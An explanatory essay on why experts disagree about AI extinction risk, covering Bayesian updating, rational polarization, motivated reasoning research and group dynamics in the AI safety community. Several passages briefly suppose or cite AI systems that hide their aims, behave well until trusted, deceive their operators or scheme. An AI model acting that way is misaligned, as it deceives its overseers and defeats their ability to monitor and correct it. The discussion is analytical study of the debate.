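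The breakdown also depends on how the categories are drawn. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate category for forecasts and traced the dispute over existential risk to causal premises alone. Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted arguments from summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they did not check how well the models had sorted the disagreements. One host chose all the guests, and a guest from 2018 may appear to contradict one from 2026 partly because the second has seen eight more years of AI.

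The study also covers only what people say, and Koçak and colleagues write that they "make no claims about why speakers make the arguments they do". A guest whose fortune depends on AI is unlikely to give that as a premise, and may sincerely say that progress will be gradual. People who reason towards the answer they want also have the most freedom with forecasts and causal claims, because nobody can check most of them yet. One would therefore expect the pattern in the table both from honest people with different premises and from people whose wishes steer their reasoning.

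### Two pictures of the future

Some writers think that the two sides differ in their whole outlook and not just in particular premises. The writer of Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares reading both sides to looking at the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. In one picture AI is a normal technology, like electricity, to which society will adapt with safety research and regulation. In the other, which Yudkowsky and Soares present in their book, a superintelligence kills everyone. (The article gives Yudkowsky's odds as 99.5%, although International Business Times reported that he gives no percentage.)

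The writer trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument, but found it strangely hard with existential risk from AI. The writer attributes this to each side having a worldview, in which basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values all support one another. The headline makes this charge only against people who are concerned about the risk, although the article describes the sceptics in the same way.

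A worldview could explain why Erik is calmer than Maria at every step. It would also make people hard to persuade, because someone who gives up one part of it still has the other parts as reasons to return to it. But calling the cause a worldview explains little until someone identifies which part matters most. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, that seems to be the speed of progress, since agreeing about it would remove five of their seven clashes.

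Some people worried about AI risk suggest that many AI researchers stay calm because they confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions, wait for an unmistakable warning, expect future AI to resemble the systems they know, and think of extinction as a story instead of something that would happen to their own families. The first mistake is easy to make. A cautious weather forecaster may predict an ordinary winter, while a cautious dam builder prepares for the worst winter in a century.

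This explanation assumes that the researchers already believe the risk is substantial and fail to act on that belief. A sceptic can reply that many of them have no settled probability and doubt that abstract arguments can establish much without direct evidence, so their survey answers are a poor guide to what they believe. Such doubt reflects a stricter standard of evidence rather than a lapse in reasoning, provided that they apply the same standard to reassuring theories. One such theory is LeCun's claim that better AI systems will also be easier to control, which likewise concerns machines that nobody has built.

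### When the same evidence divides people

People can also come to disagree when they start with the same estimate but interpret the evidence differently. Suppose Nadia and Paul both put the chance that AI is dangerous at 20%, and then a year passes in which no AI system does serious harm of its own accord.

Nadia expects dangerous AI to give itself away. She puts the chance of a quiet year at 0.3 if AI is dangerous and 0.9 if it is safe, so her new estimate is

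$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.78} \approx 7.7\%$$

Paul expects dangerous AI to behave well at first, because a system with aims of its own would do better to wait until people trust it. He puts the chance of a quiet year at 0.9 whether or not AI is dangerous, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his estimate stays at 20%.

Paul may seem to be making excuses. We can test this by asking what he would have concluded from a bad year. He gives a bad year a 0.1 chance whether AI is dangerous or safe, so it shouldn't change his estimate either, whereas Nadia's would rise to 64%. If Paul dismisses the quiet year but treats the next incident as a warning, he did not really believe his own numbers.

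*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses a chess game to show that the same evidence can even move careful people in opposite directions. Two spectators glance at the board and agree that White is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing White concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Jones is playing White concludes that Jones is.

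Jern and colleagues work out when the same evidence can move two people's opinions in opposite directions, assuming the two differ only in their starting opinions and agree about how everything in the situation is connected, including all the conditional probabilities. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, both people must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing White in a chess game.

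For Nadia and Paul, that other factor is whether dangerous AI would hide. Suppose they both come to think that safe AI is clumsy enough to have only a 0.6 chance of a quiet year. They also agree that dangerous AI has a 0.3 chance if it doesn't hide and a 0.9 chance if it does. After a quiet year, Nadia's probability that AI is dangerous falls from 20% to 11% because she is sure dangerous AI wouldn't hide, while Paul's rises from 20% to 27% because he is sure it would.

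In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, Jern and colleagues found that people whose beliefs had this sort of structure drew further apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. They also suggest that it could explain an older study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both sides became surer of their views about whether nuclear power is safe. The supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that safety means containing them, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants disagreed in a similar way about what it would mean if evaluators caught an AI system with dangerous abilities.

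Jern and colleagues claim only that such explanations are possible, because nobody knows what the people in those studies assumed. In their own experiment, they tried to control the assumptions. They showed 417 people a chart of how many earlier patients had each of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results.

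In one version of the experiment, one test result indicated a common disease from the likelier class, and the other indicated a rare disease from the less likely class. A careful reasoner should dismiss the second result as an error and become more confident. Among people the researchers had reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair because prior beliefs affected responses in the predicted direction, but many participants' reasoning didn't match the model.

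### Seeing it coming

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, thinks that models like these miss the familiar fact that people can often predict polarisation. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether philosophers can draw a sharp line between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Most Oxford students thought philosophers could and most Harvard students disagreed, so he could guess what he would come to believe at each. Someone choosing between an AI safety institute and a robotics company could probably make a similar guess about their future p(doom).

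In standard Bayesian models, a careful reasoner can't expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. The probability they give a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If Nadia expects next year's evidence to make her more worried, she should be more worried already. Dorst grants in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that the standard models explain many aspects of polarisation, but argues that they can't explain predictable shifts in opinion.

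His answer depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people unsure how they ought to respond. He imagines someone named Haley who, after each toss of a fair coin, sees a string of letters with gaps. The string can be completed to make a word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. When Haley finds a word, she is certain the coin landed heads. When she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it.

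In Dorst's model, Haley should be a third confident of heads when no word exists. She should be two-thirds confident when she has missed one, because a string that hides a word looks more like one. If she finds half of the words that exist, her average confidence in heads is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 58\%$$

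Yet only half of the tosses land heads. After enough tosses, Haley becomes almost certain that more than half did. Thomas, who gets solvable puzzles only when the coin lands tails, becomes almost certain that fewer than half did, though neither of them wanted a particular answer.

Something similar could happen with AI. A safety researcher gets good at noticing how safeguards fail, and an engineer gets good at noticing why an alarming laboratory result wouldn't occur in a real product. Both skills are real, but each makes one kind of evidence easier to recognise. The two might agree about nearly every case they discuss and still disagree about the risk of extinction, because their overall opinions rest on far more cases than they can remember. This would help explain why people in the adversarial collaboration changed their minds so little even though they could repeat each other's arguments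 well.

Dorst also draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly's argument that people do well to spend more of their limited time checking surprising findings than expected ones. The engineer who reads an alarming paper three times and a reassuring one once may be protecting her job, or she may just have found the alarming paper more surprising.

Dorst's model works only if Haley forgets each string but keeps the confidence it gave her. At every step she expects the next puzzle to make her more accurate, yet she can foresee at the start that the whole series will mislead her. Dorst still calls each step rational. One objection is that Haley, having foreseen the result, should correct for it at the end. Dorst replies that she doesn't know which opinions she is too confident in, so she would expect lowering her confidence in any one of them to make it less accurate. This explains how careful people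 could drift apart, but it is a weak defence of the opinions they end up with.

### Shouldn't they agree anyway?

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to leave little room for honest disagreement. If two people start with the same prior, follow Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates of an event's probability, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence and never share it. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

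Another careful person's estimate is evidence. Suppose Nadia's estimate is 7.7%, and she learns that someone with the same prior, who reasons as well as she does, puts the risk at 20%. She can infer that he has seen something worrying, and he can infer that she has seen something reassuring. As long as their estimates differ, each can still learn from the other.

People still disagreed widely after the adversarial collaboration, so at least one of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem must have failed. As Dorst notes, people don't have common knowledge that they have all been rational. They may also have different priors, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

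In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that people typically go on disagreeing because each assumes that they reason better than the other, an assumption they would criticise in anyone else. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreement dishonest, though people may also be deceiving themselves. In the dispute over AI, both sides have better grounds for trusting their own judgement, since superforecasters can cite their forecasting record and safety researchers can cite their knowledge of the subject. But people on each side still tend to decide that their own qualification matters more.

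Philosophers have a similar dispute about how peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question, should respond when they disagree. In a well-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither is usually better at arithmetic, so it seems that both should become less sure of their answers. Some philosophers conclude from this that peers who disagree should generally move towards each other's views. Others reply that it matters who reasoned well, and that a friend who got the sum right has less reason to move than one who got it wrong.

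People who want to compromise on p(doom) still have to choose how to average their estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which suits a rule that works by multiplying odds, gives 1.7%, about a sixth as much.

The philosopher Adam Elga, who thinks that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight, points out that people in large disputes seldom count their opponents as peers. They disagree about so many related questions that each has reason to think the other's judgement is poor. LeCun, for instance, thinks that Yampolskiy is wrong about how gradual progress will be, whether guardrails can work and whether rogue systems can be stopped. If LeCun is right on these questions, he has little reason to defer to Yampolskiy about extinction, and Yampolskiy can reason the same way about LeCun. But each would then be relying on his own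 disputed views to decide how much weight to give the other's opinion.

### Where do the priors come from?

The rational account doesn't explain why people have the priors they do. Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a person from a prior, but not which prior to start with. The sceptics started from humanity's record of survival and the concerned from the fate of large mammals, and both are sensible starting points. The reasoning that follows can't explain why one person finds the first more natural and another the second.

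Cohen had no view on the disputed question when he chose Oxford, and the choice gave him no evidence about it. He would probably have come to believe the opposite at Harvard, perhaps with arguments that seemed just as good to him. He might have got his opinion from excellent teaching or from wanting to fit in. We couldn't tell which from how well he reasoned once he was there.

Across all the AI risks discussed on the podcast, Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. People who build AI products may have learned from experience that they can control what they build, or they may be reluctant to believe that they are helping to create a danger.

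## Does intelligence protect people from motivated reasoning?

Many of the people who disagree about AI and extinction are unusually intelligent, and many weigh evidence for a living, so they might seem less likely than others to reason toward the conclusions they want. Psychologists have tested for decades whether intelligence protects people from this, mostly with questions about gun control, climate change and other subjects that divide Americans.

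### Reasons for a welcome conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) set out what is still the standard account. People who want to be accurate use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the question, while people who want a particular answer use those that seem most likely to produce it. But they can reach that answer only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable.

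Suppose a man wants to believe he is a good driver. When he asks himself whether he is, he remembers getting everyone home through the snow before he remembers scraping the neighbour's car. Both memories are accurate. He then reads that people his age have slow reactions, and wonders how the researchers chose their sample. He wouldn't have wondered this if the article had praised older drivers. But if he had crashed three times since Christmas, he would struggle to make a convincing case however he searched his memory.

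In one of Kunda's own experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear, coffee drinking made no such difference. The comparison with men is useful because heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes presumably knew about as much about coffee, and only the women had a reason to want the article to be wrong. (A woman who has drunk six cups a day for years in good health does have some evidence of her own, though not very much.)

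Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people reason one-sidedly because the ability to reason evolved mainly for persuading others and judging what others tell them. They call this the argumentative theory. A persuader has little use for objections to her own case, so people easily think of reasons for their side and settle for weak ones, but demand better from an opponent. Psychologists use the term "myside bias" for the tendency to favour one's own side when judging evidence. On this theory, a person can become biased about a claim just by taking a side, even without hoping that the claim is true.

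The theory also predicts that people reason better when they argue with each other. This happens with a well-known logic puzzle, which only about one person in ten solves alone but most small groups solve. The concerned and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued for eight weeks and hardly converged. That doesn't refute the theory, because anyone who solves the puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, which nobody can do with a forecast for 2100.

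### Skin cream and gun control

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that intelligence can make bias worse. The study tested a theory about identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group that holds a certain view.

According to the theory, an ordinary citizen who is mistaken about climate change does no measurable harm, because one person's vote and shopping don't affect the climate. But if they disagree with their friends about it, they may lose trust, company or even work. It therefore makes a kind of sense for people to read the evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their friends, and those who are good at reasoning should be better at this. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts come to signal which group a person belongs to.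 Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

In spring 2013, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. It had nine questions, and the average participant got 3.7 right. Each participant then saw the results of an invented experiment. In one version, it was a trial of a new skin cream:

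| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. At a glance, the cream seems to work. Of the people who used it, 223 got better and only 75 got worse, and 223 is also far more than 107. But the groups differ in size, so the comparison has to be between proportions:

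$$\frac{223}{223 + 75} \approx 75\% \qquad\qquad \frac{107}{107 + 21} \approx 84\%$$

People did better without the cream. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Another group saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. Two more groups saw the numbers as counts of cities where crime rose or fell, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through one such case, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. A hasty reader concludes that gun control increases crime, but crime fell in a larger share of the cities that had it.

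59% of participants got the problem wrong. When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and about three-quarters of the top tenth in numeracy gave the right answer. When the data were about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did. Numerate liberals did well when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, but hardly better than other liberals when the data showed the opposite. The pattern was reversed for conservatives.

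Kahan and colleagues estimated that people were more likely to find the correct answer when it matched their politics. The match raised their chance by 45 percentage points if they had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and by 25 points if they had answered only three correctly, so the more numerate people were more divided.

Their explanation is that people think hard only when they have a reason to. If a reader glances at the table and likes the answer she gets, she stops there, whether or not she is good with numbers. If she dislikes the answer, she looks again, and is likely to find the mistake if she is good with numbers. On this explanation, skill with numbers makes people more accurate only when the correct answer suits them.

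### Attempts to repeat the result

The extra division among numerate people was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the original data were consistent with anything from a slight effect (4 points) to a very large one (36 points). Many researchers have since tried to replicate it.

An early attempt at replication was Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017). They found that people engaged in motivated reasoning, but not that more numerate people did so more. Kahan objected that their study differed too much from the original to count as a failed replication, and a guest post on the site of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), examined whether it was a convincing one. Kahan and Peters also argued that such experiments need a large, representative sample of Americans, and suggested that other attempts had failed because they lacked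 one.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They used the original numbers and registered their plan in advance. They also wrote versions about health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes to see whether the effect was specific to guns.

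Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, and it did so just as much when the correct answer went against their politics. On gun control, the subject of the original study, the effect of politics was actually larger among less numerate participants (19 points) than among more numerate ones (2 points), although the difference between the two groups could be chance.

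Stagnaro and colleagues also count earlier replication attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. These counts depend partly on judgment. Stagnaro and colleagues call a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a paper by philosophers, lists it among those that did not find the effect. The philosophers' paper describes the science as "hardly settled", which seems a little generous to the original finding, since the test that best met Kahan's own conditions found no effect.

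The weaker claim, that people with good reasoning skills are still biased, has better support. *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports three studies with 2,799 people who interpreted data on gun control. Participants were again more often right when the answer suited them. The first two studies tested whether this bias was related to numeracy or effort and found that it wasn't. Training in statistics didn't reduce the bias.

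McKenna and Dunning also looked at the reasons people gave for their answers. On Kahan's explanation, a numerate person who dislikes the first answer looks again and works out the proportions. But participants didn't give valid statistical reasons for the right answer more often when it was welcome, and instead reached it by a bad argument. This is hard to explain on Kahan's account but fits Kunda's theory well, because her theory requires only that a justification seem reasonable to the person who uses it.

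### Clever people on both sides

The gun table result covers only one ability, numeracy, and one task. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed a wider set of experiments in 2013 and concluded that intelligence has little to do with myside bias.

In one of those experiments, some American students read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash, and about 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Others read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the college entrance exam favoured their own country's car about as much as those with lower scores.

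The result is surprising because intelligent people do better on most tests of reasoning. They can usually set aside their own opinion when told to, but many apparently don't think of doing so otherwise. Most participants in this research were university students, few of whom have low ability, so any link with intelligence could be stronger in the population as a whole.

Education doesn't reliably reduce disagreement either. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) used a large American survey to compare beliefs about six scientific subjects. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, people with more education or more knowledge of science were more divided along political or religious lines. Beliefs about genetically modified food and nanotechnology showed little sign of this pattern. So knowledge went with greater division only on subjects already tied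 to political or religious identity.

That survey only recorded what people believed, so it couldn't show that education had made them disagree more. Educated people may simply know better which opinion belongs to their side. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022) covers a wider range of issues and gives more reason for hope. Knowledge of basic science was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs about science, and the paper recommends teaching science and critical thinking instead of worrying about ideology. Much of the more worrying research concerns a few notorious disputes, which researchers chose because people were already fighting over them.

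### Did they want it, or expect it?

None of these experiments separates the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe, a weakness that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examine in detail in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. Liberals and conservatives differ in both their wishes and their beliefs about guns, so either could explain why they read the same data differently. Experimenters can randomly assign which table each person sees, but not each person's politics.

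Prior beliefs alone could produce the whole pattern that Kahan and colleagues found. Two hypothetical readers, Carla and Dev, don't care at all about gun politics. From what they have read, Carla is 90% sure that a study of handgun bans will find that the bans reduce crime, and Dev is 90% sure it will find the opposite. Each glances at the table and gets the impression that crime rose more often with a ban. Both know their first impressions of such tables are right 80% of the time.

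By Bayes' rule, the chance that the impression is correct is

$$\text{Carla: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\% \qquad\qquad \text{Dev: } \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 97\%$$

Carla should suspect that she has misread the table, so she looks again. Dev has no reason to. If the first impression was wrong and Carla is good with numbers, she will find the mistake that Dev misses. An experimenter who sees only their answers and voting records will conclude that Dev's politics distorted his reasoning, even though neither of them wanted a particular answer to be right.

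One remedy is to ask people beforehand what they believe, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. After they adjusted for prior beliefs, people were still about 8 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 9 points before the adjustment. This suggests that wishes do matter, unless the survey measured prior beliefs too crudely to remove the effect of those beliefs. The adjustment can also remove some of the effect of motive. If Dev believes that bans fail only because he has spent ten years reading about guns in the company of people who love them, his prior belief is partly a product of motive.

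Another remedy is to pay people for correct answers, which should weaken their wish to be loyal without changing what they believed before the experiment. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood tried this with numerical tasks, and payment reduced the bias of some partisans but not others. So motive probably caused part of the bias, at least in the people who responded to payment. A third approach is Kunda's study of coffee drinkers, which compared people with similar habits but different stakes.

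### Do people move when they see evidence?

Reading a table correctly is also a strange test of open-mindedness, because a person could understand what a study found and refuse to change their mind, or misread the study and change it anyway. A newer project directly measured how much people changed their minds.

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together psychologists who had published opposing claims about whose political beliefs are the most rigid. Some thought conservatives were the most rigid, some thought neither side was more rigid than the other, and some thought people at both extremes were the most rigid. The group listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, but only one was acceptable to all of them: how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

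Across the two studies, 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. Some saw a statement that liberals would like, such as that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents. Others saw its conservative counterpart, that state economies do better under Republican governors. They then saw evidence for the statement, attributed to a source that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and rated the statement again.

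On every subject, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence, and between 11% and 25% moved away. In the first study, liberals moved by 20 points on average and conservatives by 18. People one standard deviation more extreme than average moved only about 1 to 1.5 points less. Because these effects are so small, Bowes and colleagues advise psychologists to study when people become rigid instead of which side is more rigid.

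The collaborators agreed about the size of every effect but expected their colleagues to disagree about what it meant. A small difference appeared in both studies, which people who think conservatives are more rigid could cite as support, while people who think neither side is more rigid could point out that it was close to zero.

These results are more encouraging than the gun experiments, but they may overstate how well people respond to evidence. Some participants probably guessed that the researchers wanted them to raise their ratings. Nobody checked whether participants still held their new opinions a week later, and all the evidence they saw supported one side, with no rebuttal. The project also didn't try to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs.

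An argument's tone may also affect how people respond to it. In experiments described in *The Fairest Test*, people read counterarguments tailored to issues they cared about deeply. Mild counterarguments made them less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. This is a reason to doubt that calling people "doomers" will moderate their views.

### From gun control to AI

None of these studies measured bias about extinction from AI. The safest conclusion to apply to that debate is that intelligence does not guarantee freedom from bias, so the intelligence of a Turing Award winner or a superforecaster does not rule out motivated reasoning. The stronger claim, that the most intelligent people are the most biased, rests largely on a finding that has mostly failed to replicate, so critics can't treat a sophisticated argument about AI as a sign that its author is rationalising.

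Expertise may not help much more than intelligence. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan points to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether it supported conclusions they found exciting. Still, most participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public, who lose nothing by misreading a table about guns. Superforecasters have made hundreds of predictions and learned which ones were wrong. That ought to discourage wishful thinking, but nobody gets this kind of feedback on predictions about extinction.

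Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, that people need a plausible justification for what they want to believe, is also weaker for AI risk. Someone who has crashed three times can't easily believe he is a good driver, but someone who wants to believe that AI is safe, or that it is deadly, can find respectable arguments for either view.

The table experiment would be easy to adapt for AI researchers. Some would see the numbers as results for a skin cream, and others as results for a safety technique, with columns for systems that deceived their operators and systems that didn't. The experimenters would ask for each person's p(doom) and what they expected the technique to do. They would also need to compare people who had the same expectations but different stakes in the answer.

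Even a small bias could matter if it always pointed the same way. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 208. Suppose a person reads each new piece of evidence almost fairly, but gives it a likelihood ratio 10% too favourable to their own side. After 56 independent pieces of evidence, their odds would be wrong by

$$1.1^{56} \approx 208$$

Many people in this debate have read far more than 56 papers and posts about it. A 10% slant on each would be hard for an experimenter to detect and even harder for the reader to notice.

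## Does belonging to a group shape views on AI extinction?

In the adversarial collaboration, each side expected to learn the most if its own experts changed their minds. This suggests that groups matter, but a belief can become associated with a group in four ways.

One explanation for a belief being common in a group is that people who already hold it join the group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others join a safety institute, 30 of its 39 recruits will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind.

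A new member of a group may adopt its views because she trusts her colleagues' judgement, which is called informational influence. For example, if she has read a tenth of the literature and her colleagues have read the rest, she may take their worry as evidence that the risk is high. She may also conform because she fears losing her standing, which is called normative influence. She might privately put the risk at 1% but tell her colleagues 20%, and after a year of saying it she may believe it. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

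Discussion among like-minded people can push them further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss subjects such as climate change. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers. One likely reason is that people in like-minded groups hear many arguments for the view they already favour and few against it.

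| How group and belief come together | Prediction | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Believers join | Members were worried before they joined | Ask applicants, and follow the ones who don't get in |
| Members trust each other | A colleague's opinion matters less once members know the reasons for it | Give members the reasons and see whether the bare opinion still moves them |
| Members fear losing standing | Members sound more like the group in public than in private | Compare signed answers with anonymous ones |
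| Like-minded discussion pushes views out | The average moves further in the direction it already leaned | Randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups |

### The network around AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied people concerned about existential risk from AI as a community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a community produces ideas and decides which to believe. The paper traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It then describes how these ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including web forums and careers advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

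Careers advice mostly attracts people already inclined to worry about AI, while members of a forum can both learn from each other and see which opinions win approval. But researchers in most fields also spread ideas through papers, meetings and prizes, so the existence of such channels is weak evidence that members' reasoning has gone wrong.

Ahmed has since made a stronger charge. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency* presents her as explaining that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community. However, several concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates when governments began to take the risk seriously. Good news from outside the community should have made little difference to them if the spiral fully explained their concern.

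The idea that AI could endanger humanity is also older than the effective altruism network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Effective altruism may still help to explain who believes this today.

The AI safety network is close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work together, live together and date each other. Prominent researchers also credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Much of the network's funding comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January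 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the article's criticism comes from inside the network.

Hiring depends partly on whom people already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. The Alignment Forum, a selective website for technical discussion, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. Such filters probably keep out a lot of poor work, but they could also keep out good critics, who would find it harder to earn that trust.

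Trust can mislead people even when nobody is seeking approval. Suppose Nina puts the risk at 5% and thinks that a careful colleague is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real. She meets five worried colleagues. If they reached their opinions independently, her odds should rise by a factor of $2^5 = 32$:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 32 = \frac{32}{19}, \quad \text{or about } 63\%$$

But if four of them got their opinion from the fifth, she has only one independent opinion to go on, and her estimate should rise to just 9.5%. A community whose members all trust each other can easily count the same argument many times.

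A team of researchers quoted by Transformer raises this problem with studies of "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden aims. Most of these studies come from "a small set of overlapping authors", and the team compares the field with ape language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw.

People in the field know that belonging to a group can shape their views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked safety researchers to rely on their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. Some people with looser ties to the field find the insiders' arguments fairly persuasive but lower their estimate to account for groupthink, ending up with a probability of extinction near 5%. The size of that adjustment is a guess, and if this became common, insiders who wanted to move outsiders to 20% would have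 a reason to say 60%.

There is less evidence of normative pressure. Some effective altruists say they have felt pushed to accept an argument outright when they only wanted to give it some weight. They have also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried, but all four mechanisms predict that change. The people who move may have been growing more worried anyway, and when they arrive they find well-informed colleagues, new friends whose approval they want, and many conversations with people who agree.

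Others in the same community say they felt more pressure before they joined, which would mean that joining removed a bias. They say the idea of machines killing everyone sounded like science fiction to them and everyone they knew, and they could consider it properly only once they had friends who didn't laugh at it.

The search for arguments may also produce something like group polarisation. People who work full-time on the risk have probably spent far more effort looking for reasons to worry than anyone has spent looking for reasons to relax. The usual reply is that this imbalance matters less now that the field is older, because after so many arguments a new one seldom changes much, and anyone can examine the existing ones directly. This reply is reassuring only if good critics have examined those arguments.

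The audience at Soares's Harvard event also moved in the direction it already leaned. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up a band, to 60–80%. But the audience had spent the hour listening to a speaker and a critic, not discussing the subject among themselves, so the rise may just show that Soares was persuasive. The 25 people from universities didn't differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure, though everyone there had chosen to come.

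### Pressure on the sceptics

The sceptics belong to groups too. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likened their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. Young researchers who wanted jobs in departments with this attitude had a good reason to keep quiet about extinction.

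If researchers were keeping quiet about their worries, surveys should have shown more worry than their field's reputation suggested. AI Impacts' 2023 survey may have done so, since more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. However, worried people may have been more willing to reply. Academics can also think a risk is real and still consider most research on it poor.

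If social pressure shapes academics' views, they should also express more worry once the subject becomes respectable, even without new evidence. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of respectability.

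Some companies have similar norms. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that people there faced a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, staff will sound less worried in what they publish than they are.

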